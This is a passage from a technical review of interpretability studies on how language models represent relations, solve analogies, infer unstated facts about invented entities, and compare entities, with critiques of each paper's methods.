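A function vector might represent a relation across different styles of prompt or only in one style. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They presented antonyms, categories ("table" and "furniture") and translations as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For antonyms and categories, each relation's function vectors were similar across languages. In multiple-choice prompts, however, the vectors for these two relations were similar to each other and unlike those from open questions.

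They then looked for heads that represent the relation regardless of format. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of prompts and calculated how well the similarity between two outputs predicted whether the prompts shared a relation. They call the summed outputs of the three best heads a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so these vectors are more stable than function vectors but still depend somewhat on the format.

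With one example in the prompt, the larger model's concept vectors were still grouped by format. They became grouped by relation mainly when a second example was added. A proportional analogy supplies only one pair, so the model may represent the relation less stably.

The model sometimes formed the right concept vector but still gave the wrong answer. Opiełka and colleagues therefore regard concept vectors as detectors of a relation, which later layers may or may not use. They found no such detectors for "previous" and "next". The highest score of any head was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the other relations. Yet the larger model correctly named the previous or next item in familiar lists 98 percent of the time. On puzzles that apply "next" to letters, its accuracy fell from 35 percent with the normal alphabet to zero with heavily shuffled ones. The model may have learned particular sequences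 without forming a general representation of order, but the method could also have missed a nonlinear representation.

A follow-up paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), extended the comparison to seven relations and added two Qwen 2.5 models. In all four models, the five best heads for function vectors did not overlap with the five best for concept vectors. The researchers compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that alternated between English antonyms and French translations. In one example from Llama 3.1 70B, the last word was "salty". An antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from all three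 types of prompt raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points.

On average, though, concept vectors had a weaker effect than function vectors from a matching format, and they had very little effect in prompts without examples. The heads that represent a relation most consistently are therefore not the ones that contribute most to the answer. None of the seven relations (antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes, translation, past tense and plurals) required the model to recall a fact about a named entity.

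### Analogies between known facts

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied proportional analogies about entities, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", in Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They took pairs from AnalogyKB, a collection based on Wikidata, removed relations that have several correct answers or change over time, and generated 50,000 analogies.

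Two filters separated analogical reasoning from other reasons for success or failure. The first removed analogies about facts that the model failed to complete when prompted directly, for example with "The author of 1984 is". The second removed analogies that the model could solve without the comparison, because it still answered "George Orwell" when the prompt left out Jane Austen or consisted only of "1984 is to". This filter would discard the Picasso analogy from the running example if the model continued "Pablo Picasso is to" with "painter".

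Of the analogies left after filtering, Qwen2.5-14B solved 1,478 and failed 1,122. The other two models failed slightly more than they solved. These figures probably overstate how often models fail at analogies, because the shortcut filter removes easy ones, but they show that a model can know both facts and still not connect them. Lee and colleagues sampled 500 solved and 500 failed analogies for each model.

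### Which words the answer depends on

A further experiment used attention knockout to stop the final position ("to") from attending to one earlier part of the prompt at a time, in windows covering a fifth of the layers. Blocking the first entity (*Persuasion*) made little difference. Blocking the second (Jane Austen) or the third (*1984*) in the middle and upper layers clearly reduced accuracy, and the second mattered in slightly earlier layers than the third.

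The first entity could still matter indirectly, because the second comes after it and can take up information from it. Knockout of the final position doesn't affect that route. But the model may also make little use of the first entity. "Physicist" suggests the relation by itself because it names a profession, and even "Jane Austen" suggests that the answer should be an author. The shortcut filter doesn't test for this, because it removes the second entity or the whole first pair but never the first entity alone.

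The experiments on function vectors give some reason to take this possibility seriously. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified attend mostly to the answers in the examples. When the researchers shuffled the answers, for instance by pairing countries with the wrong capitals, GPT-J still got 39.1 percent of new inputs right on average across the six tasks, compared with 5.5 percent without examples. The model must therefore get a good deal of information about the task from the answers alone. As a simple test for proportional analogies, one could replace Marie Curie with a painter and see whether the model still answers "painter" for Picasso.

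In failed analogies, blocking the word "as" in the early and middle layers also had a large effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that "as" either received the wrong information or did not pass information on. However, the effect is not directly comparable with the one in solved analogies, because they measured accuracy for solved analogies and counted any change in the generated text for failed ones. Almost any disturbance may change a low-confidence answer, so the effect doesn't necessarily mean that "as" caused the failure.

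### Missing relations or missing attributes

A model may fail an analogy because it hasn't retrieved enough about the entities or because it hasn't represented the relation between them. Lee and colleagues call the first kind of information attributive and the second relational, and they used Patchscopes to look for both. To find attributive information, they inserted an entity's vector into a prompt for a short description and counted a success if the description mentioned at least one entity from Wikipedia paragraphs related to the subject.

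For relational information, the second prompt listed three pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ended with an incomplete fourth pair. For the vector at "Jane Austen", the fourth pair was "Persuasion is to x", with the vector in place of x. The test succeeded if the model named the right relation, "author of".

Attributive information was present in the second and third entities up to the middle and upper layers, whether or not the model solved the analogy. Relational information lasted into the upper layers at the third entity in solved analogies but was much less common in failed ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures mostly reflect a missing relation. The similar results for attributive information are unsurprising, since the first filter had already removed facts the model didn't know, and a description needed only one related name to count.

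The test for relational information has a more serious problem, because the second prompt contains the other member of the pair. Even if the inserted vector only identifies Jane Austen, the model can infer "author of" because *Persuasion* is in the prompt. The prompt used to test the vector at *Don Quixote*, the third entity, even contains the correct answer, since it ends with "x is to Miguel de Cervantes". A success may therefore show only that the vector identifies the book, not that the model represented authorship while solving the analogy.

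This doesn't explain why failed analogies scored lower, since their prompts gave the same help. Their vectors may indeed have lacked the relation. Or the failed analogies may have contained more obscure pairs or more relations that are hard to put into words, and the second prompt would also work less well for those. The test needs a control in which the vector for "Jane Austen" comes from a sentence unrelated to *Persuasion*. If the model still answered "author of", the relation would have come from the second prompt.

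### Repairing failed analogies

Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the failures for three relations: a country's official language, a book's author and a musical piece's composer. They first replaced the opening pair of each failed analogy with a pair from a solved analogy about the same relation. For example, if "Persuasion is to Jane Austen" hadn't led to the right author of *1984*, another book and its author might.

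For the analogies that still failed, they copied the vector at the second entity into the position of "as". They tried every combination of source and target layers and reported the best one. Copying worked best from early to middle layers at the second entity into early layers at "as".

| Failed analogies corrected by | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
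| The patch, of those left | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Either repair | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Psychological research cited in the paper suggests that people's main difficulty with analogies is finding the relation, and that applying it is then fairly easy. The models failed on more than 60 percent of these analogies even when the first pair had worked in other analogies. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying the relation is a separate difficulty for the models.

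The first repair does not show whether the new pairs were better or merely different, because the researchers had selected analogies on which the model had failed with the original pair. If the model could find the author of *1984* with half of all possible first pairs, replacing a failed pair with a random one would correct the answer about half the time. Substituting pairs from other failed analogies would provide a fair comparison.

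Llama 2 13B has 40 layers, so the second repair has 1,600 possible combinations of source and target layer. Choosing the best one on the same analogies used to measure the result inflates the figure somewhat. The problem is milder than in the back-patching experiments by Biran and colleagues, who could use a different combination for every question. A gain of 26 to 38 percent from a single combination is unlikely to be due to selection alone.

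It is less clear why the patch helps. It moves everything in the vector, including the identity of Jane Austen, and sends a partly processed vector through the early layers again. The improvement could come from the relation, from having the second entity in the prompt twice, or from the additional processing. Patching in another author's vector would help distinguish these explanations, since it would supply the right kind of answer but the wrong person.

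None of the three relations in the repairs was a profession. Each book and piece of music also leads to a particular person, whereas "physicist" is a common noun that applies to many people. This could make the profession easier to infer from the first pair, so the repair rates may not apply to the Curie analogy.

### Analogies between stories

Lee and colleagues also gave instruction-tuned models a short story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. The distractor used similar words but had a different structure. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered 197 of 360 questions correctly in both orders of the options. Linear probes on single attention heads could tell analogous stories from merely similar ones, with an average accuracy of 82.9 percent in layers 20 to 30. Lee and colleagues also counted how often a word in one story and a word in the other were each other's closest match, as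 "house" and "lungs" were in one example. When the model chose correctly, the analogous story had more of these matches than the distractor. When it chose wrongly, the distractor had more in most layers. The researchers did not intervene on the matches, so these may accompany a correct choice without causing it.

### How analogies fit the accounts of recall

The results best fit the staged account, with the second entity playing the role that words like "profession" play in a direct question. In the knockout experiments, the second entity mattered in slightly earlier layers than the third, much as the relation usually reaches the final position before the subject's attribute does. Function vectors work when they arrive early enough for later layers to use them, which also suggests that the model establishes the relation before it retrieves the answer. If the models that failed really had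 the attributes but not the relation, they failed at selection, after enrichment had succeeded.

The additive account can also explain the knockout results if "physicist" raises the scores of all professions and Picasso's name raises the scores of all his attributes. However, function vectors for antonyms show that the relation can change what later layers compute, not just raise the scores of suitable words.

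Lee and colleagues kept only facts that the models could already recall, so their study hardly tests the lookup account. A linear map can turn Picasso's vector into "painter" only once the model has identified the relation. It does not explain how the model identifies that relation, which is the step that makes an analogy harder than a direct question.

The wrong answers could provide further evidence. If the model hasn't inferred the relation, it should tend to answer with another of Picasso's attributes, such as "Spain" or "Guernica". If it has inferred the relation but not applied it to Picasso, it should name the wrong profession, perhaps repeating "physicist". Lee and colleagues analyzed all failures together, so their results don't show which kind is more common.

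## How analogy arises in small models trained on invented entities

When Lee and colleagues tested analogies in pretrained models, they could check which facts a model had learned but not what text it was trained on. If a model completes "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" with "George Orwell", its training data may have included a similar comparison. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on facts about invented entities. They know every fact in the training data, so if the model reliably answers questions about withheld facts, it must have inferred the answers from other facts. They can also test the model throughout training to see when this ability appears.

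### Two groups with the same pattern of relations

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, divided invented entities into two groups of equal size. They assigned a random relation to every ordered pair in the first group and gave the corresponding pairs in the second group the same relations. With three entities per group, some of the facts might be:

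| First group | Second group |
|---|---|
| Ana $r_1$ Ben | Xan $r_1$ Yve |
| Ana $r_2$ Cleo | Xan $r_2$ Zoe |
| Ben $r_3$ Cleo | Yve $r_3$ Zoe |

The model also learns some matches between the groups, marked by the token $f$, such as "Ana $f$ Xan" and "Ben $f$ Yve". In the analogy test, it must complete "Cleo $f$" with Zoe. No training fact mentions Cleo and Zoe together, but $r_2$ leads from Ana to Cleo and from Ana's match, Xan, to Zoe. Because $f$ specifies the mapping, the model doesn't have to infer which relation the question is about, unlike in the proportional analogies of the previous section. The composition test uses chains withheld from training, such as "Ana $r_1$ $r_3$", which leads through Ben to Cleo.

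The default model had one layer with one attention head, and its data contained 20 entities and 10,000 relations. In training, the model first memorized the facts, then solved the withheld chains, and only later solved the withheld matches.

The delay may be partly because the chains are easy. Each group has 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 relations almost every relation belongs to just one pair in each group. The second relation in a chain then nearly determines the answer, and the model only has to pick the right group. The default analogy test is also very small. Each run withholds one of the ten matches, and the results average three runs. However, analogy also appeared in versions with 100 entities.

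Analogy was much more sensitive than composition to the data and training settings. It did not appear with 100 relations, and with 1,000 it appeared but later faded. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights throughout training, made analogy appear sooner at moderate strengths but prevented it at the highest strength, where composition still succeeded. Models with vectors of 128 or 256 entries learned analogy more readily than models with 64 or 512. Deeper models did poorly at first but well once the team adjusted the learning rate.

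### Aligned embeddings and a shared shift

Minegishi and colleagues divide the mechanism into two parts. First, training moves the input vectors of the two groups into matching arrangements. They track this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between matched entities:

$$E = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{matched}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Second, the attention head copies the entity's vector to the position of $f$, where the residual stream adds it to the vector of $f$ itself. The sum points to the matching entity:

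$$h_{\text{Cleo}} + h_f \approx h_{\text{Zoe}}$$

Suppose Ana is at $(1, 0)$, Ben at $(2, 0)$ and Cleo at $(3, 1)$, while Xan is at $(1, 2)$, Yve at $(2, 2)$ and Zoe at $(3, 3)$. The model can learn $h_f = (0, 2)$ from the first two matches, and adding it to Cleo's vector gives Zoe's. This is the Word2Vec rule with a learned shift. (In the real model, the target is Zoe's output vector, which can differ from her input vector.)

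During training, the energy fell and attention from $f$ to the entity rose before the model solved the withheld matches. The third measure, the cosine similarity between $h_f$ and the difference between the two matched entities' vectors, rose along with performance.

The energy alone would be weak evidence for a shared mapping. In the example it is 12, because each of the three pairs is 2 apart. If the pairs were each 1 apart but in different directions, the energy would fall to 3, yet no single shift would connect the groups. The cosine similarity is therefore better evidence for the second part. A fixed shift also suits this task better than it suits professions, because every entity has exactly one match.

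### The same signs in Gemma and Llama

To look for this mechanism in pretrained models, the team gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 a prompt describing two small groups of numbered entities. Entity 1 had relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3, while entity 6 had relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. The team matched 1 with 6 in the prompt and asked which entity matched 3. The smaller model gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 74 percent. In both models, the energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed a similar pattern, as did the larger Gemma model on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

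Alignment developed during training in the small model, but from layer to layer in Gemma, whose weights stayed the same. The facts about the numbered entities were in Gemma's prompt, so this experiment doesn't show that facts stored in the weights become aligned in the same way. It also tested only the first part of the mechanism, not whether Gemma adds a shared shift. The energy could fall simply because all the entities' vectors move closer together, so measuring the energy between mismatched pairs would be a useful control. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational and that patching experiments are still needed.

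The result also depended on the prompt's format. When the team removed the brackets and letters that marked the numbers as entities, the smaller Gemma model gave 7 a probability of only 9 percent and ranked 6 higher.

### Inferring a property from a resemblance

A different kind of analogy starts from two similar entities and ascribes a further property of one to the other. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied when training produces this inference. Each pair of entities $a_i$ and $a'_i$ comes with three training facts:

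$$(a_i, r_1) \to b_i, \qquad (a'_i, r_1) \to b_i, \qquad (a'_i, r_2) \to c_i$$

The first two are similarity facts, which give both entities the same property $b_i$. The third is an attribute fact about $a'_i$ alone. The test is whether the model completes $(a_i, r_2)$ with $c_i$. This measures whether the attribute carries over from $a'_i$ to $a_i$, not whether the conclusion is true.

Their model has a single attention layer followed by a linear layer. For a prompt of one entity and one relation, it computes the scores

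$$s = \lambda\, W V X \alpha$$

where $X$ contains the two tokens' vectors, $\alpha$ their attention weights, $V$ transforms what attention reads, $W$ turns the result into one score per answer, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The token vectors are random, fixed and at right angles to each other, so no two entities resemble each other at the start.

The first theorem concerns joint training on all three kinds of facts. Training adjusts the attention weights and $V$ first, then $W$. If the vectors are large enough, the initial weights and learning rate are small enough, and the similarity facts appear often enough, then with high probability the training loss becomes small and the model gets every test question right. The main step in the proof is that $V$ gives the two entities nearly the same direction:

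$$\cos(V a_i, V a'_i) = 1 - o(1)$$

Here $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that approaches zero as the vectors grow.

This happens because each training fact pushes the entity's transformed vector towards the initial output weights of its answer. Both entities have the answer $b_i$, so both move in the same direction. The attribute fact also pushes $a'_i$ towards $c_i$, which is nearly at right angles to $b_i$. If the similarity facts appear $\kappa$ times as often as the attribute fact, a rough estimate of the similarity is

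$$\cos(V a_i, V a'_i) \approx \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 + 1}}$$

This gives 0.71, 0.95 and 0.98 for $\kappa = 1$, 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues measured 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94 in one-layer transformers. All three models got every test question right, so the property can transfer even when the resemblance is only moderate.

### Why the order of training matters

Two further theorems cover training in two phases. If the model learns both similarity facts first, the two entities become aligned. When $W$ then learns in the second phase that $a'_i$ has the property $c_i$, what it learns also applies to $a_i$, and the test error is again zero.

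In the opposite order, the first phase contains $(a_i, r_1) \to b_i$ and $(a'_i, r_2) \to c_i$. These facts push the two entities in unrelated directions, and their cosine similarity stays close to zero. The second phase adds $(a'_i, r_1) \to b_i$. The model has now learned the same facts, but its test error is $1 - 1/N$ for $N$ pairs, no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that $V$ stays fixed in the second phase, so the late similarity fact can't align the entities. This assumption partly builds the failure into the theorem, so experiments that trained all the weights throughout are important evidence. The table shows how often the property carried over.

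| Model | Joint training | Similarity first | Attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, invented facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

For the three pretrained models, Xu and colleagues used sentences about ordinary things, such as "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture". The models had to classify the chair. They had almost certainly read that chairs are furniture, so this test lacks the main advantage of invented facts. Prior knowledge could explain why they still got a third to a half of the answers right when they learned the attribute first. It is less likely to explain the differences between training orders, since each model started with the same knowledge whatever the order.

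The evidence that alignment causes these differences is weaker. In Llama, joint training produced slightly more similar vectors but fewer correct answers than learning similarity first. In Qwen-3-8B, the full vectors showed little difference between training orders, so the team compared only the strongest fifth of MLP activations at the relation words. That measure separated the attribute-first model from the other two.

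### A true and a false profession

Suppose that Nadia Orlen and Tobias Fenn both work for Kestrel Labs in Port Ansel. Training has stated that Fenn is a chemist but has said nothing about Orlen's profession. Let the first entry of a vector stand for the employer, the second for the city, the third for Fenn alone and the fourth for Orlen alone:

$$x_{\text{Fenn}} = (2, 2, 1, 0), \qquad x_{\text{Orlen}} = (2, 2, 0, 1)$$

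As in the linear account, each vector is a sum of separate parts. Their cosine similarity is $8/9$, or about 0.89. Learning that Fenn is a chemist adds a multiple of his vector to the output weights for "chemist". If these start at zero and the multiple is 0.5, they become $(1, 1, 0.5, 0)$. The score of "chemist" is then

$$\text{Fenn: } 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, \qquad \text{Orlen: } 2 + 2 = 4$$

Someone who shares only Fenn's city would score 2. If no other profession scores above 4, the model predicts that Orlen is a chemist, even though its training data did not include that fact.

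If Orlen is actually the laboratory's accountant, the model does the same calculation and gets the wrong answer. It has learned to predict her profession from her employer and city, which don't determine it. Training the model on the fact that she is an accountant, with the same step size, gives "accountant" the weights $(1, 1, 0, 0.5)$. She then scores 4.5 for "accountant" and 4 for "chemist", so the correct answer leads by only 0.5. Fenn also now scores 4 for "accountant".

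In the theorem, each pair shares a property that no one else has. A real employer may have chemists, accountants and drivers. Orlen's vector would then resemble the vectors of all these employees, and the model might favour whichever profession is most common among them. Such errors could also affect enrichment, and are one possible reason Mark Messier's name brought up two teams he never played for.

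Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether larger models make such unfounded inferences. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. In one experiment, they paired each profession with an arbitrary colour. The models learned everyone's profession but only a fifth of the people's colours, and then had to predict the rest. The correct colour had an average rank between 0.82 and 1.84 among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. A model that always ranked the five colours above the five professions but guessed among the colours would average 2. Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3-8B therefore applied the arbitrary rule to the remaining people to some extent, but OLMo-7B did little better than guessing. When the rule matched real knowledge, as with cities and their languages, the average ranks were between 0 and 0.13.

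### Identity bridges

Xu and colleagues also apply their result to chained questions. Suppose a model learns that Irène Joliot-Curie's mother is Marie Curie and that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Learning the first fact moves Irène's vector towards the output weights for "Marie Curie", and learning the second moves Marie Curie's input vector towards the output weights for "Warsaw". The model has no information that the Marie Curie it gives as an answer is the same person as the one in the next question.

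An identity bridge is a training example that maps an entity to itself, such as "Marie Curie" to "Marie Curie". Training on it pushes Marie's input vector in the same direction as that of her daughter Irène, and the model then also associates Irène with "Warsaw". In the GPT-2 experiments, adding the bridge raised the success rate from 0 to 99.7 percent.

But this success is indistinguishable from a false inference. The test prompt contains only the first entity and the second relation, so for Irène it amounts to "Irène was born in". "Warsaw" counts as the correct answer, although Irène was born in Paris.

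Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, include both relations in the prompt but still describe the solution as a shortcut. Like a purely additive account of recall, their simplest model adds up scores for each word, so it can't reliably choose between the birthplaces of Irène's mother and husband. Accuracy fell as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine. It also fell in GPT-2 and in small models with Llama, Qwen and Gemma architectures. Lin and colleagues suggest that large models already gain a form of identity bridge in pretraining, because they learn to copy and restate text.

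### What carries over to large models

These studies show that a model can learn to correctly answer questions whose answers were not in its training data, without a separate inference step. Researchers studying recall therefore can't assume that a correct answer about an obscure person comes from a stored fact about that person.

Results from small models are limited evidence of how often analogy arises in large ones. The theorem treats each entity as a single token with no initial resemblance to any other, whereas real names often share tokens. Small changes to a toy model can also reverse its behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a one-layer attention model that can represent the same functions. The version with separate value and output matrices inferred facts withheld from training, but the version that merged them into one matrix, as theorists often do for convenience,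 only memorized its training data.

Training order probably matters more for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Pretraining text mixes similarity and attribute facts, which is closer to joint training. But someone who fine-tunes a model on new employees could teach it their professions before the facts that make them resemble each other. The theory predicts that the model would then carry over fewer professions from one employee to another, both correct and false.

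## Comparing two entities: shared attributes, order and shortcuts

When two people have similar vectors, training can lead a model to give one person the other's profession. Similarity can also affect how a model answers questions that compare two people. Asked "Do Marie Curie and Niels Bohr have the same profession?", a model may retrieve "physicist" for each and compare the results. But it could also answer yes because the two are similar in general, as European Nobel laureates of the same era, or because it tends to say yes regardless of who is named.

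### What each explanation predicts

All of these routes can lead to the right answer for Curie and Bohr, so other pairs are more informative. Frédéric Chopin was born in Poland and moved to Paris, as Curie did, but he was a composer. Marie Curie's daughter Ève was a writer. Chien-Shiung Wu was a physicist from China who worked in the United States.

| Marie Curie and | Correct answer | Retrieve and compare | Overall resemblance | Similar names |
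|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Frédéric Chopin | no | no | probably yes | no |
| Ève Curie | no | no | probably yes | yes |
| Chien-Shiung Wu | yes | yes | less likely yes | no |

A model that retrieves and compares should give the same answer when the names swap places, and its answer should match the professions it gives when asked about each person separately. If a researcher changes only the profession in Bohr's vector, the answer should change. Order and fame have more influence on questions such as "Who was born first, Curie or Bohr?", where a model can pick the first name or the more famous one.

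Most of the research concerns rankings of this kind, which need a simpler computation. To decide whether Curie was born before Bohr, a model can score "yes" with one term from each person:

$$s(\text{yes}) = \text{year}(\text{Bohr}) - \text{year}(\text{Curie}) = 1885 - 1867 = 18$$

Such a sum can't detect a shared profession, for the same reason that adding up first names and surnames can't single out the physicists. If it gives high scores to Curie with Bohr and to Kahlo with Picasso, it must also give a high score to Curie with Picasso or to Kahlo with Bohr, although neither of those pairs shares a profession. The model has to combine the two professions in some other way, such as by multiplying them. Evidence that a model can subtract birth years therefore doesn't show that it can compare professions.

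### Shifting a person's birth year

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether Llama 3 8B Instruct uses stored numbers when it compares people's birth years, people's death years and the latitudes of places. They took entities from Wikidata, kept those whose values the model stated correctly, and made 5,000 yes/no questions about pairs of them. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered 75.6 percent of the birth-year questions correctly, 74.8 percent for death years and 56 percent for latitudes. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model often compared two entities incorrectly even though it could state both values correctly.

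The team then looked for a few directions in the vectors at the two names that track the number in question, using a method called partial least squares. Five directions together predicted each attribute well, with an $R^2$ above 0.8 (1 would be a perfect prediction). To test whether the model uses this information, they left the first name alone and moved the vector $h$ at the last token of the second name along the strongest direction $v$:

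$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $\alpha$ shifts Bohr's birth year from 1885 to 1850, the answer to "Was Curie born before Bohr?" should change from yes to no. For birth and death years, moving along $v$ clearly changed more answers than moving in a random direction, but only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, the effect on birth years peaked around layer 11 and disappeared by about layer 16. This timing fits the staged account, in which attention heads have read the attribute from the name by the middle of the network. For latitudes, the advantage over a random direction was small, which is unsurprising because the model was close to guessing.

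El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts both numbers and then compares them. But they counted every changed answer as a success, whichever way it changed, so a shift that only made the model say "no" more often would also count. A better test would check whether a later year for Bohr produces "yes" and an earlier one "no", with the answer switching close to 1867. They also intervened only at the second name, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the first person's year.

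A transformer can learn to retrieve two entities' values for an attribute and compare them. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained a small model on 1,000 invented entities with 20 attributes, each of which had one of 20 ordered values. The model learned to generalize only long after it had fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking. By layer 5 it held each entity's value at that entity's position, and the remaining layers compared the two values. The same lower layers perform both lookups at the same time, so comparison avoids the difficulty of chained questions, where the second lookup can't begin until the first has finished.

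### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

When asked to compare two entities, pretrained models often don't behave as if they retrieved both values and compared them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of entities on ten attributes, including the length of rivers, the population of cities and people's number of social media followers. They presented each pair in 12 versions, combining six wordings with both orders of the names. They also asked for each entity's value separately, so they could check whether the model's choice was correct, whether it agreed with the values the model had stated, and whether those values implied the correct ranking.

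The models' stated values ranked the entities correctly much more often than their direct choices did. The smallest models' values were good enough to rank the entities well, but their choices were barely better than chance. Choices improved with model size, though not always because the stated values improved. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave better values than some much larger models.

The method somewhat favours the stated values. For each entity, the researchers used the most confident of three answers, and if a reply contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth. The choices, by contrast, came from all 12 versions, including questions about the smaller entity, on which models tend to do worse. This difference in method may enlarge the gap, but it doesn't explain why the choices depended on the order of the names.

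To measure that dependence, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of comparisons. In half of them the larger entity came first, in half it was the more popular one (judged by page views), and in half its name was closer than the other's to words such as "longest" in a set of word vectors. The model's stated values also implied the right ranking in exactly half. Since the four cues varied independently, the team could calculate for each cue $F$

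$$RR_F = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ favours the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ favours the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference.

| Cue | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B; the strongest shortcut in every model |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words like "longest" | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Model's own stated values | around 1.5 in the largest models |

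Balancing the cues meant discarding most of the data, because some combinations were rare. Only 90 of the 4,703 country comparisons for Llama 3 1B remained. The ratios therefore separate the effects of the cues but don't measure how often each cue misleads a model on ordinary questions.

A logistic regression given only three surface cues (order, popularity and word associations) predicted 59 to 70 percent of each model's choices on average. For the smallest models, these cues predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. The numbers were the better predictor for larger models, though the cues still predicted about 65 percent of choices in the largest ones.

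The largest models followed their numbers mainly when the two values were far apart and when the numbers were accurate and stable across wordings. Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a more principled choice between two strategies. But a model that always adds up the same two influences would show much the same pattern. Suppose the lead of the first-named entity A over B is

$$s(A) - s(B) = w\,(v_A - v_B) + c$$

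where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the retrieved values and $c$ is a bonus for coming first. With $w = 1$ and $c = 2$, A loses if B's value is 5 higher but wins if B's is only 1 higher. The value decides the first case and the order decides the second, without any switch between strategies. Larger models might simply have a larger $w$ relative to $c$. The study measured only outputs, so it can't distinguish these possibilities, nor can it show whether a small model retrieves the values during a comparison and then lets order outweigh them.

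Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answered raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and agreement with their stated values by almost as much. In the two larger models, the effects of order, popularity and association nearly disappeared. Agreement was still far from perfect, partly because a model may write different numbers while reasoning from those it gives when asked directly. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for the Grand Colombier. While reasoning about which was lower, it wrote 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly picked Mount Davis. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. In other cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

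### How the strategies succeed one another during pretraining

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied when these shortcuts develop. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences that state correct comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger area. At each training snapshot, they fitted a regression to the model's choices between entities 1 and 2:

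$$P(\text{model picks } 1) = \sigma\!\left(w_1 \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_2 \log\frac{v_1}{v_2} + b\right)$$

Here $n$ is how often the entity had been mentioned in training so far, $v$ is its true value, and $b$ captures a preference for the first or the last name. Each term's importance was judged by how much accuracy the regression lost without it.

When comparison sentences made up 0.1 percent of the data, the models first picked the more frequent name, then the name in a particular position, and finally, from about step 2,500, the correct one. With 0.01 percent or none, they stayed in the position phase, and with 1 percent they skipped that phase. Preferring the frequent name is a reasonable first guess, since texts mention large countries more often than small ones (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). When Chan and colleagues selected texts that mentioned all entities about equally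 often, the frequency phase weakened and the models learned to compare correctly sooner. This is causal evidence that how often each name appears drives the first phase, although selecting texts this way also changes their topics.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept relying on position throughout training. The 13-billion version began to track the true values after about 1 trillion training tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. At the first available snapshot of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its answers for 15 of 18 types of question. These included eight of the nine types that ask for the smaller entity. The more frequent name is usually wrong for those questions, so early knowledge of the answers can't explain the model's preference for it. The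 results also fit the finding by Lehmann and colleagues that an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B was especially prone to follow the order of the names.

Chan and colleagues call the last phase the correct algorithm, but the regression shows only that the model's choices follow the true values. The model might subtract two retrieved numbers, or it might have memorized the answers to many individual pairs. Memorization is a particular concern for the small models, whose training sentences had the same wording as the test.

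### Whether two names belong to one person

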